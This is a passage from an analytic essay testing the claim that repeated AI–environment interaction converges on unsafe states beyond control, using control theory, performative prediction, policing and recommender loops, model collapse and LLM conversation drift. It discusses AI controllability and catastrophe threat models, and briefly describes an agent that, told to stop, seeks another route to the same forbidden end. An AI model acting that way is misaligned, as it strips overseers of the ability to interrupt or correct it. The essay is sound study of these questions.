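# When repeated AI–environment interaction converges on unsafe states, and when control can prevent it

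## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

Many AI systems take in data that their own earlier outputs helped to create. A recommendation system influences what people watch, and the record of what they watched goes into its next round of training. A software agent edits a file and later reads the edited version. Engineers call this a feedback loop, meaning that a system's outputs change its own later inputs. Åström and Murray point out in a textbook on feedback and control that simple cause-and-effect reasoning is circular here, because the system and its environment influence each other, so one has to analyse them together.

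Some writers on AI safety, chiefly Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry, argue that repeated interaction between advanced AI and the physical world would converge on conditions lethal to humans, and that nobody could prevent it. Their central term is an "AGI convergent dynamic that is impossible to control". Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits* defines this as repeated interactions between an AGI's internals and its surroundings that converge on unsafe conditions and lie outside "even one theoretical limit of control". Ellen uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that senses and acts in several domains and can modify itself.

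This definition combines two claims. The convergence claim is that the loop ends in harmful conditions after enough rounds. The no-prevention claim is that no available input changes where the loop ends.

A system can tend towards an unsafe state that control could prevent, and an outcome can be beyond control without being unsafe. The Wright brothers' early aircraft was unstable, as Åström and Murray recount, and the pilot had to correct it continuously to keep it from crashing. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, note that the sun will go on rising whatever anyone does, so it would be odd to credit humanity with control over it, but the sunrise harms nobody. An outcome can also be both unsafe and impossible to prevent. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, describe a car approaching a traffic jam at speed, which can still stop in time if it brakes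 now. If it accelerates instead, it won't crash immediately, but a few moments later it will be unable to avoid hitting the stationary cars however hard it brakes.

Feedback can produce runaway behaviour, but it can also keep a system stable. For example, the opposed actions of insulin and glucagon keep human blood glucose near 90 milligrams per 100 millilitres. The presence of a loop is therefore not enough to settle either claim, and anyone who asserts that a particular loop converges on harm has to say what drives it there.

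The words "even one" in Ellen's definition also need care, because a theoretical limit may rule out something that safety doesn't depend on. A thermostat cannot hold a room at exactly 20 °C, because heating systems respond with a delay, but it can still keep the pipes from freezing. An argument from a limit therefore has to show that the limit makes it impossible to avoid harm, not just to achieve exact control or complete prediction.

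A reworded version, last updated in July 2025, partly does this. *Limits to Control*, which Remmelt Ellen signs with his first name, defines a fundamental limit as an absolute limit on the capacity to reach some states rather than others, following from physics or from how the system signals information. Ellen now writes of AI that "cannot be sufficiently controlled", a weaker phrase than "impossible to control". The term's name still refers to convergence, but its definition no longer does. The definition now requires only that the AI's components, as they learn and adapt, explore some states that are both unsafe and beyond a fundamental limit. This change matters little if one visit to an unsafe state is fatal, but it matters a lot if people can recover, because passing through an unsafe state is then much less serious than settling in it.

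### The state equation

Control theory, the branch of mathematics and engineering that studies how to steer changing systems, has a standard notation in which both claims become definite. Bertsekas (2017), in *A Series of Lectures on Approximate Dynamic Programming*, writes a system that changes in steps as

next state = f(state, control input, disturbance), or x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)).

The state x is everything about the system and its surroundings needed to work out what can happen next. If knowing earlier steps would still improve the forecast, the proposed state is incomplete and must include more information. For example, a chatbot's reply depends on earlier messages as well as the user's latest one, so the latest message alone is not the state of the conversation. The state space is the set of all possible states, and the unsafe set is the part of it that counts as harm and that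 the system must never enter.

The control input u is the part of the next step that the controller can choose. The controller may be a person, an institution, a program or the AI itself. Bertsekas lets the permitted inputs depend on the state. For example, a firm with no money left has fewer options than it had the year before. He also separates a sequence of inputs fixed in advance from a feedback policy, a rule that picks each input after looking at the current state. The Wright brothers' pilot needed a feedback policy because no list of corrections written before take-off would have worked.

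The controller does not choose the disturbance w. Bertsekas treats it as random, with a known probability distribution, while Bajcsy and Fisac treat it as the worst case within stated bounds. This choice changes what a negative result means. In the worst-case treatment, a state is unsafe if some run of bad luck or hostile behaviour would lead to failure whatever the controller did. This does not mean that failure will happen. Ellen's convergence claim requires that it will, so a proof that no controller can guarantee safety would not establish her claim.

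The remaining term is f, the rule that turns one state into the next. The notation still works when an AI modifies its own rules, provided the state includes everything the AI can rewrite. Eslami and Yu (2026) define the state this way in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, which covers AI agents that operate machinery. Their state contains the physical condition of the machine along with the agent's memory, its adjustable parameters, its current control strategy, the arrangement of its software components and a description of its current goal. They rank agents on five levels by how much of this the agent may alter while it runs, from nothing to its own objectives. The model should also include delays, since answers from external tools arrive late. The resulting state is large and awkward to analyse.

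A much smaller example has all the same parts:

x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with u(t) between −1 and 1, and the unsafe set |x| ≥ 10.

Here x is a single number that measures departure from a desired condition, set at zero. The vertical bars mean that a departure of 10 in either direction counts as harm. Bertsekas uses the same linear form with matrices in place of plain numbers, but the classical version he describes puts no bounds on the input. This example bounds the input because real controllers have finite strength. The size of w is not yet specified. Two examples show what the symbols could stand for.

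| Part of the equation | A recommendation system | The case that concerns Ellen |
|---|---|---|
| State x | How far the material on offer has moved from what users would choose on reflection | How far some condition on Earth, such as air temperature, has moved from the middle of the range humans tolerate |
| Factor 1.2, part of f | Retraining on clicks returns each departure a fifth larger | The activity of the machines enlarges a departure that already exists |
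| Control input u | Corrections the staff can make in one round | Countermeasures people can take in one period |
| Disturbance w | News events, new kinds of user | Eruptions, weather, accidents |
| Unsafe set | A selection that does users serious harm | Conditions in which humans cannot survive |

The factor 1.2 is assumed rather than measured from any AI system, and a single number would not adequately describe a real system. The example is useful because every quantity in it is explicit, so readers can change the strength of the input or the size of the disturbance and see exactly what happens.

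### Three meanings of "control"

The equation does not define what it means to control the system, and definitions differ across the literature on AI. Åström and Murray note that the meaning of "control" varies between communities. They define it as the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems, which describes an activity more than a successful outcome.

Ellen adopts the definition of control in *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of theorems about what AI cannot do. System A controls system B if A can influence B so as to achieve A's desired subset of the state space. In the small example, this means that some choice of inputs brings x into the controller's desired range. The definition does not specify whether x has to stay there. The survey covers that separately, as safety, which it defines as not leaving the desired subset. It adds that control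 in this sense does not suffice for safety, since people often make unsafe choices themselves. It also allows several kinds of "desire". Under what it calls delegated control, the AI works out what would be best for a person in the long term and acts on that, so the arrangement would count as a form of control even if the person gave no orders.

Ellen also holds that to engineer control of AGI, one must track its effects internally (detect, model and simulate them, then compare them with a reference) and correct them externally. This is a stricter requirement than the definition. A thermostat, for example, tracks one number and has no model of the weather, the occupants or the building. The definition alone does not establish whether AGI could be controlled this simply.

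Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. As in the survey, a goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. Their definition adds the ability to choose goals, so a controller that can no longer form or revise them has lost control even if the machinery works perfectly. The definition also does not require anyone to control the AI. People might keep control of their food supply or their courts without directing the AI systems around them. They might also lose that control without any AI gaining it, as when a court receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can handle.

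In *Position*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) use "controllable" in a narrower, operational sense, and argue that aligned behaviour does not guarantee that operators can stop a deployed agent. They call an AI system controllable if explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain it while it runs, and if it remains as useful as usual when nobody sends such a signal. A stop command has to remain in force over many steps, so an agent that drops one forbidden action and then looks for another route to the same end has not obeyed it. In terms of the equation, this sense concerns whether u reaches the AI, not where x goes afterwards.

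The same system can count as controlled under one of these meanings but not under another. Suppose a company runs a financial chatbot with a perfectly reliable off switch, and over five years its customers move their savings into bad investments on its advice. Li and colleagues would call the chatbot controllable, but the customers have not got what they wanted, and switching it off would not bring back their money. Conversely, an AI that ignored every command but kept its surroundings exactly as people wished would be uncontrollable in Li and colleagues' sense. Control theorists also use "controllable" to mean that a system can be steered from any state to any other, which is a stricter requirement than avoiding one unsafe set.

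A definition can also decide the outcome of an argument in advance. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* argues that complete control of AI, defined as full predictability of its actions and total adherence to safety requirements, is unattainable. By a comparable standard, a pilot who lands an aircraft doesn't control it, because no pilot can predict every gust. Yampolskiy, writing alone, grants that some types of control are probably possible in certain situations, but expects partial control to be insufficient in most cases. His claim is more useful to debate, because the answer depends on what partial control is needed for.

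### Who, with what, against what, and for how long

Calling a system "non-controllable" is incomplete without specifying the controller, the inputs it has, the states that count as unsafe and the period in question. In the earlier example of a car near a traffic jam, the driver can prevent the collision but a passenger in the back seat cannot. The driver also needs working brakes, because a horn alone would not be enough. If the harm is a late arrival instead of a collision, braking does not help and may make matters worse. The period matters because a car that is two seconds from the jam and can no longer stop will still be undamaged for the next second.

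The first of these is easily overlooked in AI safety. Bajcsy and Fisac make the AI the controller, which must keep people safe whatever those people might conceivably do. In Ellen's question, humans are the controllers and try to keep an AI within bounds. A theorem about one arrangement needs further work before it can be applied to the other. Chin and colleagues insist that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. For example, a delivery company sets the routes and each driver steers a truck, and either may lose control while the other keeps it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the power to interrupt an AI raises the question of who should hold it.

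Ellen allows for every kind of input, since his limits are supposed to apply to control by "any method of causation". That makes the claim hard to establish, because it has to cover every method, including those nobody has thought of. The starting moment also matters, because declining to build the system is an input that exists only before the system runs. Eslami and Yu draw a similar line between choices that designers make before deployment, such as which tools an agent may use, and decisions the agent makes in operation. Even if nobody can correct a system once it is running, its designers may have been able to build it differently.

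Ellen's unsafe set is narrow. He counts AI as unsafe only if the operation of AGI pushes conditions around the planet outside the range that humans need to survive. Bajcsy and Fisac count far more as failure: states in which a person is injured, financially ruined, ostracised or psychologically harmed. A wider unsafe set, fewer inputs or a longer period each make it easier to show that nobody can avoid the unsafe set. Evidence that people cannot keep a chatbot from ever upsetting anyone is therefore weak evidence that they cannot keep AI from making the planet uninhabitable.

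The length of the period helps Ellen's claim more than any other term. "Long term" means into perpetuity in theory; in practice he first put it at over a thousand years and later at hundreds. If, for illustration, each year carried an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through ten years would be about 90%. Over 300 years it would be about 5%, and over a thousand years about 1 in 23,000. In perpetuity it would be zero, whether the 1% came from AI, asteroids or war. An argument about perpetuity therefore has to show that the operation of AI causes the catastrophe, as Ellen's definition of safety requires, and cannot rest on the length of time alone.

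## How systems that learn from their own effects converge

With no control input and no disturbance, the small example from the previous section becomes x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t). If x is exactly 0, it stays there, so 0 is a fixed point, meaning a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. In practice the system would hardly ever stay at 0, because even the smallest departure grows. A departure of 0.1 becomes 0.12, then 0.144, and after 26 steps it has passed 10 and entered the unsafe set. If the factor is 0.8 instead of 1.2, departures shrink by a fifth at each step, and the system converges to 0 from any starting state.

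With the smaller factor, 0 is an attractor, meaning a state or set of states that nearby trajectories approach and then do not leave. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states whose trajectories end at it, and may not include every possible state. Under the rule x → x², a start at 0.9 leads to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43 and so on towards 0, while a start at 1.1 leads to 1.21, 1.46, 2.14 and so on without limit. The boundary lies at 1, so a small change in the starting state can change the outcome. In these terms, Ellen's convergence claim is that conditions lethal to humans form an attractor, and that a world with self-sustaining AI starts inside its basin.

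A rule is a contraction if each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some fixed factor below 1. The rule x → 0.8x is a contraction, and x → x² is not. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and every trajectory converges to it. The basin is therefore the whole state space, so the system's history does not affect where it ends up. Small disturbances keep the state moving near the fixed point, but shocks of unlimited size can push it far away. The theorem does not establish whether the fixed point is safe.

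### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The loops in this section pass through retraining, so they are slower than those in a conversation, where a model's output can return as input within seconds. An operator deploys a model, people react to it, and the operator trains the next model on data that reflect their reactions. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

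Suppose a video platform forecasts how many hours a week people will watch one kind of video, and promotes those videos more when the forecast is higher. Without promotion, people would watch for 1 hour on average. Each hour in the forecast θ adds ε hours, so the true average becomes 1 + εθ. The platform measures what people watched and uses the average as its next forecast, because that minimizes the squared error. One round of retraining therefore changes the forecast from θ to 1 + εθ. Perdomo and colleagues use this formula in one of their proofs.

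With ε = 0.5 and a first forecast of 0, the next forecasts are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. The distance to 2 halves every round, so the rule is a contraction and any other first forecast would also lead to 2. With ε = 1.2, the forecasts are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37. There is still a fixed point, at −5, but the distance from it grows by a fifth every round. The twentieth retraining gives 187 hours, which is more than a week contains, so people must stop responding linearly before then. A real loop would end at whatever limit stopped its growth, but the formula doesn't show where that is.

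At ε = 0.5, the forecast of 2 hours is exactly right, so the platform has no reason to change it, even though the forecast causes half of the viewing.

The general result covers models with many parameters and depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. The other two quantities describe the loss, which measures the model's error. The strong convexity γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, a measure of how sharply error rises away from the best parameters. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters shift by one unit.

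Suppose two versions of the model differ by a distance d. The data they produce differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, this moves the best parameters by at most εd·β/γ. So if ε < γ/β, retraining is a contraction and converges to a single model. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the threshold in the video example is 1. When each round has only limited data, Perdomo and colleagues require ε to be below γ/(2β), and the model ends up near the fixed point.

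They also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions fails. If the loss is a straight line, and so has no curvature, the model can alternate between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly people react. But a loop that breaks the conditions may still converge. In a simulation based on 18,357 real credit records, applicants could adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look like safer borrowers. Full retraining settled within a few rounds at low sensitivity but failed to settle at high sensitivity. A method that moves the parameters only one small step per round also settled at low sensitivity, even though none of the sensitivity values they tried met the theorem's condition for that method.

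Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining gives back the same model. A stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data it produces, but another model might have far lower error on the data that it would produce itself. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a case in which retraining finds the worst model available. With simple numbers in the paper's formulas, each round multiplies the parameter θ by 0.75, so retraining converges to 0. The loss after deployment is −0.25·θ², which is 0 at the stable point and lower everywhere else (at θ = 10 it is −25). Retraining misses this because it fits each model to the latest data without accounting for how the new model will change them. Perdomo and colleagues had proved a limit on the distance between stable and best models, but Miller and colleagues point out that the limit is too loose to be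 informative in cases like this one.

The best model in this sense is best only by the operator's measure. If the loss counts forecasting errors, a bank could score very well by correctly predicting defaults that its own interest rates caused.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, obtains convergence above the threshold by adding a penalty δ on large forecasts, which divides each new forecast by 1 + δ. With ε = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the video rule becomes (1 + 1.2θ)/1.5. Its factor is 0.8, so the forecast settles at 3.3 hours. People then watch for 5 hours, so the forecast is stable but too low. This error matters less for rankings, which depend only on relative scores. Hardt argues that if clicks depend 90% on how the platform ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality, repeated retraining will eventually rank by quality, provided the platform penalises or rescales the scores.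 This result assumes that feedback is equally strong for every item. If some items respond more strongly to promotion, his formulas score them higher than their quality justifies.

Hardt also shows that two retrainings are enough to measure the strength of the feedback. In the runaway video loop, the forecast rises from 0 to 1 to 2.2 hours, and the ratio of the second rise to the first, 1.2, is ε. The platform could therefore detect the problem while the forecast was still 2.2 hours, as long as nothing else changed people's response between retrainings.

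Often the model affects only part of the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that this raises the threshold. If a quarter of the platform's data came from people who never saw the promotion and watched for 1 hour, the factor would fall from 1.2 to 0.9 and the loop would settle, though at an average of 10 hours. If those people's habits changed, the stable point would also move.

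All these results assume that a small change in the model has a limited effect on the data, which isn't always true. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a 2025 study of Wisconsin public schools, where students' chance of graduating jumps at the predicted score below which schools give them extra help. In an extreme case, the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates forever between forecasts of 0 and 1, because each forecast causes an outcome that contradicts it. Even where a stable model exists, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding it can be "PPAD-hard" just above the threshold, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method for doing so.

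Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by letting the operator choose at random among several models. If a learning method's average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, the mixture of models it produces is stable on average, however strongly or abruptly people react. In the alternating case, one such mixture forecasts just above and just below one half equally often. Half the outcomes are then 1 and half are 0, and no single forecast would have had a lower average error on them.

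### Patrols that follow their own records

Retraining can also go wrong because of what the model never observes. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study software that uses recorded crime to decide where police should patrol. Their simplest model has one officer, two districts called A and B, and an urn of balls that represents the records, with red balls for A and black for B. Each day has three steps:

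1. The officer draws a ball at random and patrols the district of that colour.
2. The officer discovers a crime there with a probability equal to the district's crime rate.
3. The ball goes back into the urn, and if the officer discovered a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in with it.

The other district adds nothing to the urn that day, whatever happens there.

If the two crime rates are equal, the share of red balls settles at a random value, which follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With 60 red and 40 black, the final share is usually within ten percentage points of 60%, so the loop tends to preserve any imbalance in the old records. More patrols don't correct the imbalance, because the officer never gets an independent look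 at both districts.

If the crime rates differ even slightly, then with probability 1 the officer ends up patrolling only the area with the higher rate. Suppose that A has a crime rate of 10% and B 11%, and that the urn starts half red and half black. About 52.4% of newly recorded crimes then come from B. This shifts the urn slightly towards B, so the officer goes there more often and later records favour B more strongly. When B's share of the urn has reached 90%, about 90.8% of new records come from B. B's share of new records is larger than its share of the urn at every point between 0 and 100%, so the only attractor is a share of 100%.

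Ensign and colleagues simulated the urn using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. For the two districts with the most recorded incidents, they started with 609 and 379 balls, the numbers of past incidents, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing per round so that old data would fade. The first district should have received 56.7% of patrols, in proportion to drug use, but its share converged on 100% over 1,000 simulated days. Reports from residents reduce the error but don't remove it. They help because they arrive even from places without a patrol. If reports and discoveries count equally, the formula in the paper (which ignores the fading) gives a limit of about 60% for the first district's share.

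The remedy changes which crimes are recorded but not how patrols are assigned. When the officer discovers a crime, the software draws a second ball and records the crime only if this ball has the other colour. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software discards 90% of the crimes discovered there. Let p be A's share of the balls, and λA and λB the two crime rates. The chance of adding a red ball is then p·λA·(1−p), and the chance of adding a black one is (1−p)·λB·p. Both contain the factor p(1−p), so new records arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates whatever A's current share, and the patrols settle at that ratio too.

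Ensign and colleagues also tested PredPol, a commercial system, in 300 simulated runs of one year each. Its allocations varied widely between runs and did not converge to the true ratio, but with the remedy they varied around that ratio. All of this assumes that police discover crime in proportion to its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the remedy might fail where they don't. Their urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols reduce crime where they go, as Perdomo and colleagues suggest they may, the records will partly correct themselves.

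### Recommendations and the interests they shape

In the policing model, the crime rates stay the same and only the records change. A recommendation system may also change the people it learns from. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) represent a user's interest in each item as a number μ, which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. They call interest weakly degenerate if it keeps reaching values arbitrarily far from where it began, and strongly degenerate if it moves away and never returns.

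Weak degeneracy occurs if the system keeps showing an item and interest in it always has some chance of rising further when it is above a certain level, and of falling further when it is below. Interest will then eventually pass any limit by chance. Strong degeneracy also requires that single steps have a maximum size and that, once interest is extreme, the average outward change stays above some fixed amount. The same theorems cover interest on a bounded scale, where degeneracy means getting arbitrarily close to one end. In a simpler version, the next interest is (1 + k)·μ + b, which has the same form as the video forecast. Interest diverges if k is positive and settles if k lies between −2 and 0, as it might if people grow tired of what they see too often.

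Their simulation had 100 items, five of which the system showed at each of 5,000 steps. For about half of the items, a click raised the user's interest and the lack of a click lowered it. For the rest, the effects were reversed. Where clicks raised interest, the rule already met the conditions for strong degeneracy, so the simulation could only show how fast it happened, not whether it would. Interests changed most slowly when the system picked items at random. Under all the other methods, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five. Greater accuracy made things worse, in that a system with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests drove them to extremes faster than two methods that had to learn by trial and error.

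Limiting how many times any item can appear prevents interests from degenerating, but the system then needs a growing supply of items. When the pool grew in proportion to time, interests stopped degenerating under random choice and both trial-and-error methods. They still degenerated under the two methods with perfect knowledge, which did not need to try new items.

It is much less clear whether real interests follow such rules. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) criticises Jiang and colleagues for treating users and items as independent, since many recommendation systems work by exploiting the connections between them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that nobody can observe interest directly. The studies of real users they review, published between 2014 and 2018, have conflicting findings. On the film site MovieLens, Nguyen and colleagues found that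 the recommendations and the films people engaged with both became less diverse over time. Flaxman, Goel and Rao linked online services to greater political polarisation, but also to more contact with opposing views. Three studies of online news found evidence against an echo chamber or filter bubble. On Facebook, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic found that users' own choices contributed more than the algorithm did. The narrowing on MovieLens fits the model, but it could also have occurred because users were finding out what they liked.

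### Models trained on the output of models

With generative models, one model's output can become the next model's training data without any person reacting in between. The simplest generative model is a bell curve. We can start with a curve whose variance, a measure of spread, is 1, draw 100 samples from it, and fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which chooses the curve that makes the samples most probable. We then draw 100 samples from the new curve and repeat. Maximum likelihood measures the spread around the samples' own average, which fits them better than the true mean does, so it underestimates the variance by 1% on average. After 1,000 generations, the expected variance is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004.

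Correcting this bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100 does not solve the problem. It keeps the expected variance at 1, but only because the variance becomes very large in a few runs. In a typical run, the variance still shrinks by about 1% per generation and converges to zero. Once all samples are identical, no later fit can restore the differences between them.

The loss comes from random error in each finite sample. Hardt shows that with unlimited data, a model trained only on its own output would not change. Other errors can have the same effect. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) identifies four sources of error in diffusion models, which are common in image generation, and shows that one of them alone is enough to make the model drift from the real data.

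Researchers call this kind of deterioration model collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites Shumailov and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024), among others, for the finding that repeated training on generated data erodes diversity and the tails of a distribution (its rarest values). Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that such studies mostly replaced the old data at each generation, whereas in practice data tend to accumulate. They confirmed that replacing the data tends towards collapse, but when they kept the original data and added each generation's output, models of various sizes and designs did not collapse. They also proved, for a simplified model, that the error stays below a finite limit however many generations follow.

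The bell curve behaves the same way. If each generation fits all the samples drawn so far, the expected variance falls by a fraction 1/(100·t²) in generation t, instead of 1/100. These losses shrink so quickly that the expected variance levels off at about 0.98. If each generation instead replaces the data but takes 10 of its 100 samples from the original curve, the expected variance levels off at about 0.95.

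By 2026, researchers have moved from debating whether collapse must happen to studying when it does. *Screening Collapse* reports that stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data and the growth of the training set. It also reports that even accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions, which Barzilai and Shamir examined in 2025. Researchers have not settled how much real data is enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, but in the experiments of *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the model remained stable when 90% of the data in each round was fresh.

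Hardt's condition is much more lenient. The share of fresh data may shrink towards zero, as long as the shares from all rounds sum to infinity. But his calculation assumes unlimited samples, so it leaves out the sampling error that makes the bell curve collapse. He also finds that keeping old data slows convergence. When half of each round's new data is real, the remaining error halves every round if the operator discards the old data. It falls only in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds if the operator keeps the old data, because the early synthetic data stays in the pool.

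Part of the disagreement comes from how collapse is defined. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that definitions vary, and counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that error does not grow without limit, but a model with bounded error could still be collapsed by this stricter standard.

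### Unsafe sets and the inputs that change the outcome

People have to decide which states are unsafe, because the mathematics of these loops does not determine that. The unsafe sets below are only examples.

| Loop | Where it settles without correction | Possible unsafe set | Input that changes where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video forecast with ε = 1.2 | Wherever some outside limit stops its growth | Average viewing above 20 hours a week | A penalty on high forecasts, or data from people who see no promotion |
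| Patrols with unequal crime rates | All patrols in the district with more crime | Patrol shares far from the shares of crime | Discarding discovered crimes in proportion to patrols |
| Recommendations | Interests at an extreme | Interests extreme enough to harm the user | New items, and a limit on how often each one appears |
| Generative model with replaced data | Almost no variety | Loss of rare cases that users depend on | Keeping the original data, or adding real data each round |

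An input that makes a loop settle can still leave it in an unsafe state. If 4 hours of viewing a week counted as harmful, the penalty of δ = 0.5 would be too small, because viewing would settle at 5 hours. Raising δ to 1 would lower that to 2.5 hours.

In all four cases the system's operator controls the input but may not want to use it. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, the method that drove users' interests to extremes fastest also maximised clicks in the long run.

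## How language models behave in repeated conversation and action

Retraining loops change a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, but a language model can also be part of a feedback loop while its weights stay fixed. Each reply it writes becomes part of the text it reads next, and so affects the following reply. The loop can also run through another AI agent that answers the model, a tool that carries out its command and returns the result, or a user who comes to believe its output and asks further questions on that basis.

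Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, splits such a loop into two parts. The generator is the model, which draws an output y(t) at random from a distribution that depends on the current text x(t). The update rule N then builds the next text:

x(t+1) = N(x(t), y(t)).

An append rule adds the model's output to the end of the existing text. A replace rule keeps only the output. A dialogue rule appends the output with a label for the speaker. The engineers who build a product choose which of these rules to use, so the same model may behave differently in two products.

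In this formula, x(t) is the context, which is all the text the model can read at step t. The context is the full state only if nothing outside it carries over from step to step. An agent's state also includes saved memories, files and the tools it can call, and a chatbot's includes what the user believes. Clearing the context does not clear the rest of the state. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) describes how settings in a shared list of tools can affect later sessions.

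Researchers usually track these loops through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts have similar numbers. An embedding captures only part of the state. Suppose two agents have just written the same sentence, but only one has a saved instruction to delete old files. The sentences have identical embeddings, but the agents' next actions may differ completely. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) therefore does not claim that embeddings form the true state space. If a loop stays in one region of the embedding space, its texts remain similar, but they may still be false or harmful.

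### Loops that rewrite a sentence

Tacheny gave a small model, deepseek-r1:8b, a sentence about the power of music to connect people, and used each output as the only input to the next step. In one loop, Tacheny asked the model to make the sentence slightly more fluent without changing its meaning, and in the other, to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea. Tacheny reports one 50-step run of each loop.

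In the paraphrase loop, the similarity between successive sentences stayed between 0.82 and 0.95, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, and similarity to the original sentence settled near 0.75. In the negation loop, the similarity between successive sentences mostly varied between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2. Tacheny's method found no cluster of similar sentences in the negation loop.

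The paraphrase run looks like a trajectory approaching an attractor, although the number of clusters depends on how wide a cluster can be. The narrowest setting gave five clusters, the middle setting gave two, and the widest gave one. The negation run is harder to interpret because the method detects a cluster only where successive sentences are similar. A loop that alternated forever between a claim and its opposite would never be counted as a cluster, despite being perfectly regular. The run shows that the text did not settle on one meaning, but it could still have had another kind of attractor.

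Tacheny tested only one model, which is not enough to establish the conclusion that the prompt controls the type of behaviour and the model does not. Other results also conflict with it. Using a different model and different measures, Kaplanski classes a paraphrase loop as oscillating and a summarise-and-negate loop as collapsing into little variety. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, also cite Wang and colleagues' (2025) finding that repeated paraphrasing ends up alternating between two versions.

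### Drift that levels off

Longer conversations raise the question of whether a model gradually departs from its original instructions. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, call this context drift and measure it against a reference model, GPT-4.1. At each turn, both models read the same conversation and assign probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word). The divergence D(t) is 0 if the probabilities agree and rises as they differ. The researchers describe its course as

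D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t),

where g is the systematic tendency to drift, η is bounded noise and δ is the effect of corrections such as reminders. If g pulls large divergences back down, D settles around some level instead of growing.

The experiments tested Llama 3.1 in two sizes and Qwen 2 7B. In one eight-turn task, the models had to write three bullet points in a formal tone while a simulated user pressed for an increasingly informal style. In the other, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. Divergence stayed within a band in both tasks. Reminding the simulated customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12%, and another model rated their replies as more consistent with that goal.

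The evidence that something pulls drift back is weaker. Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the changes in drift, D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t), and took a negative b as a sign of a restoring force. But b would also be negative if D were pure noise around an average m, with no memory from turn to turn. The next value would then be m on average whatever the current one was, so the average change would be m − D(t), and b would be −1. Four of their six fitted slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.25, close to what such noise would give. The steepest, −2.44, would multiply each departure from the estimated level by −1.44 every turn, so drift that followed the fitted line would never settle. The larger Llama model's estimated level also rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes a consistent fall.

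Drift that does not grow is a good result if its level is acceptable. In one example, the smaller Llama model exceeded its word limit on turns 2 and 3, then complied again after a reminder on turn 4. Someone who needed every answer to be short would count turns 2 and 3 as failures, even if the average was stable.

Eight turns is also a short conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several studies in which models followed instructions less well as conversations got longer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds and suggested that the original instructions lose influence as other text accumulates. These findings are compatible with a plateau, since performance can fall for a while before it levels off.

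*ContextEcho* (2026) tests 23 models from ten organisations on much longer coding sessions, one with 9,643 steps. Some models drifted from their usual assistant manner almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compressing the earlier conversation did not reliably undo the drift, but a single corrective "anchor" largely did. The models were reading transcripts that another system had produced, so the study does not show how far they would drift on their own output.

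### How long a push lasts

A loop that has settled near an attractor should return to it after a small push. Kaplanski tested this by inserting text into 30-step loops, mostly with the model gpt-4o-mini, and checking which cluster of embeddings each run ended in. Even without inserted text, two runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, because the model chooses its words partly at random. Without this baseline, a researcher could mistake chance for the effect of the inserted text.

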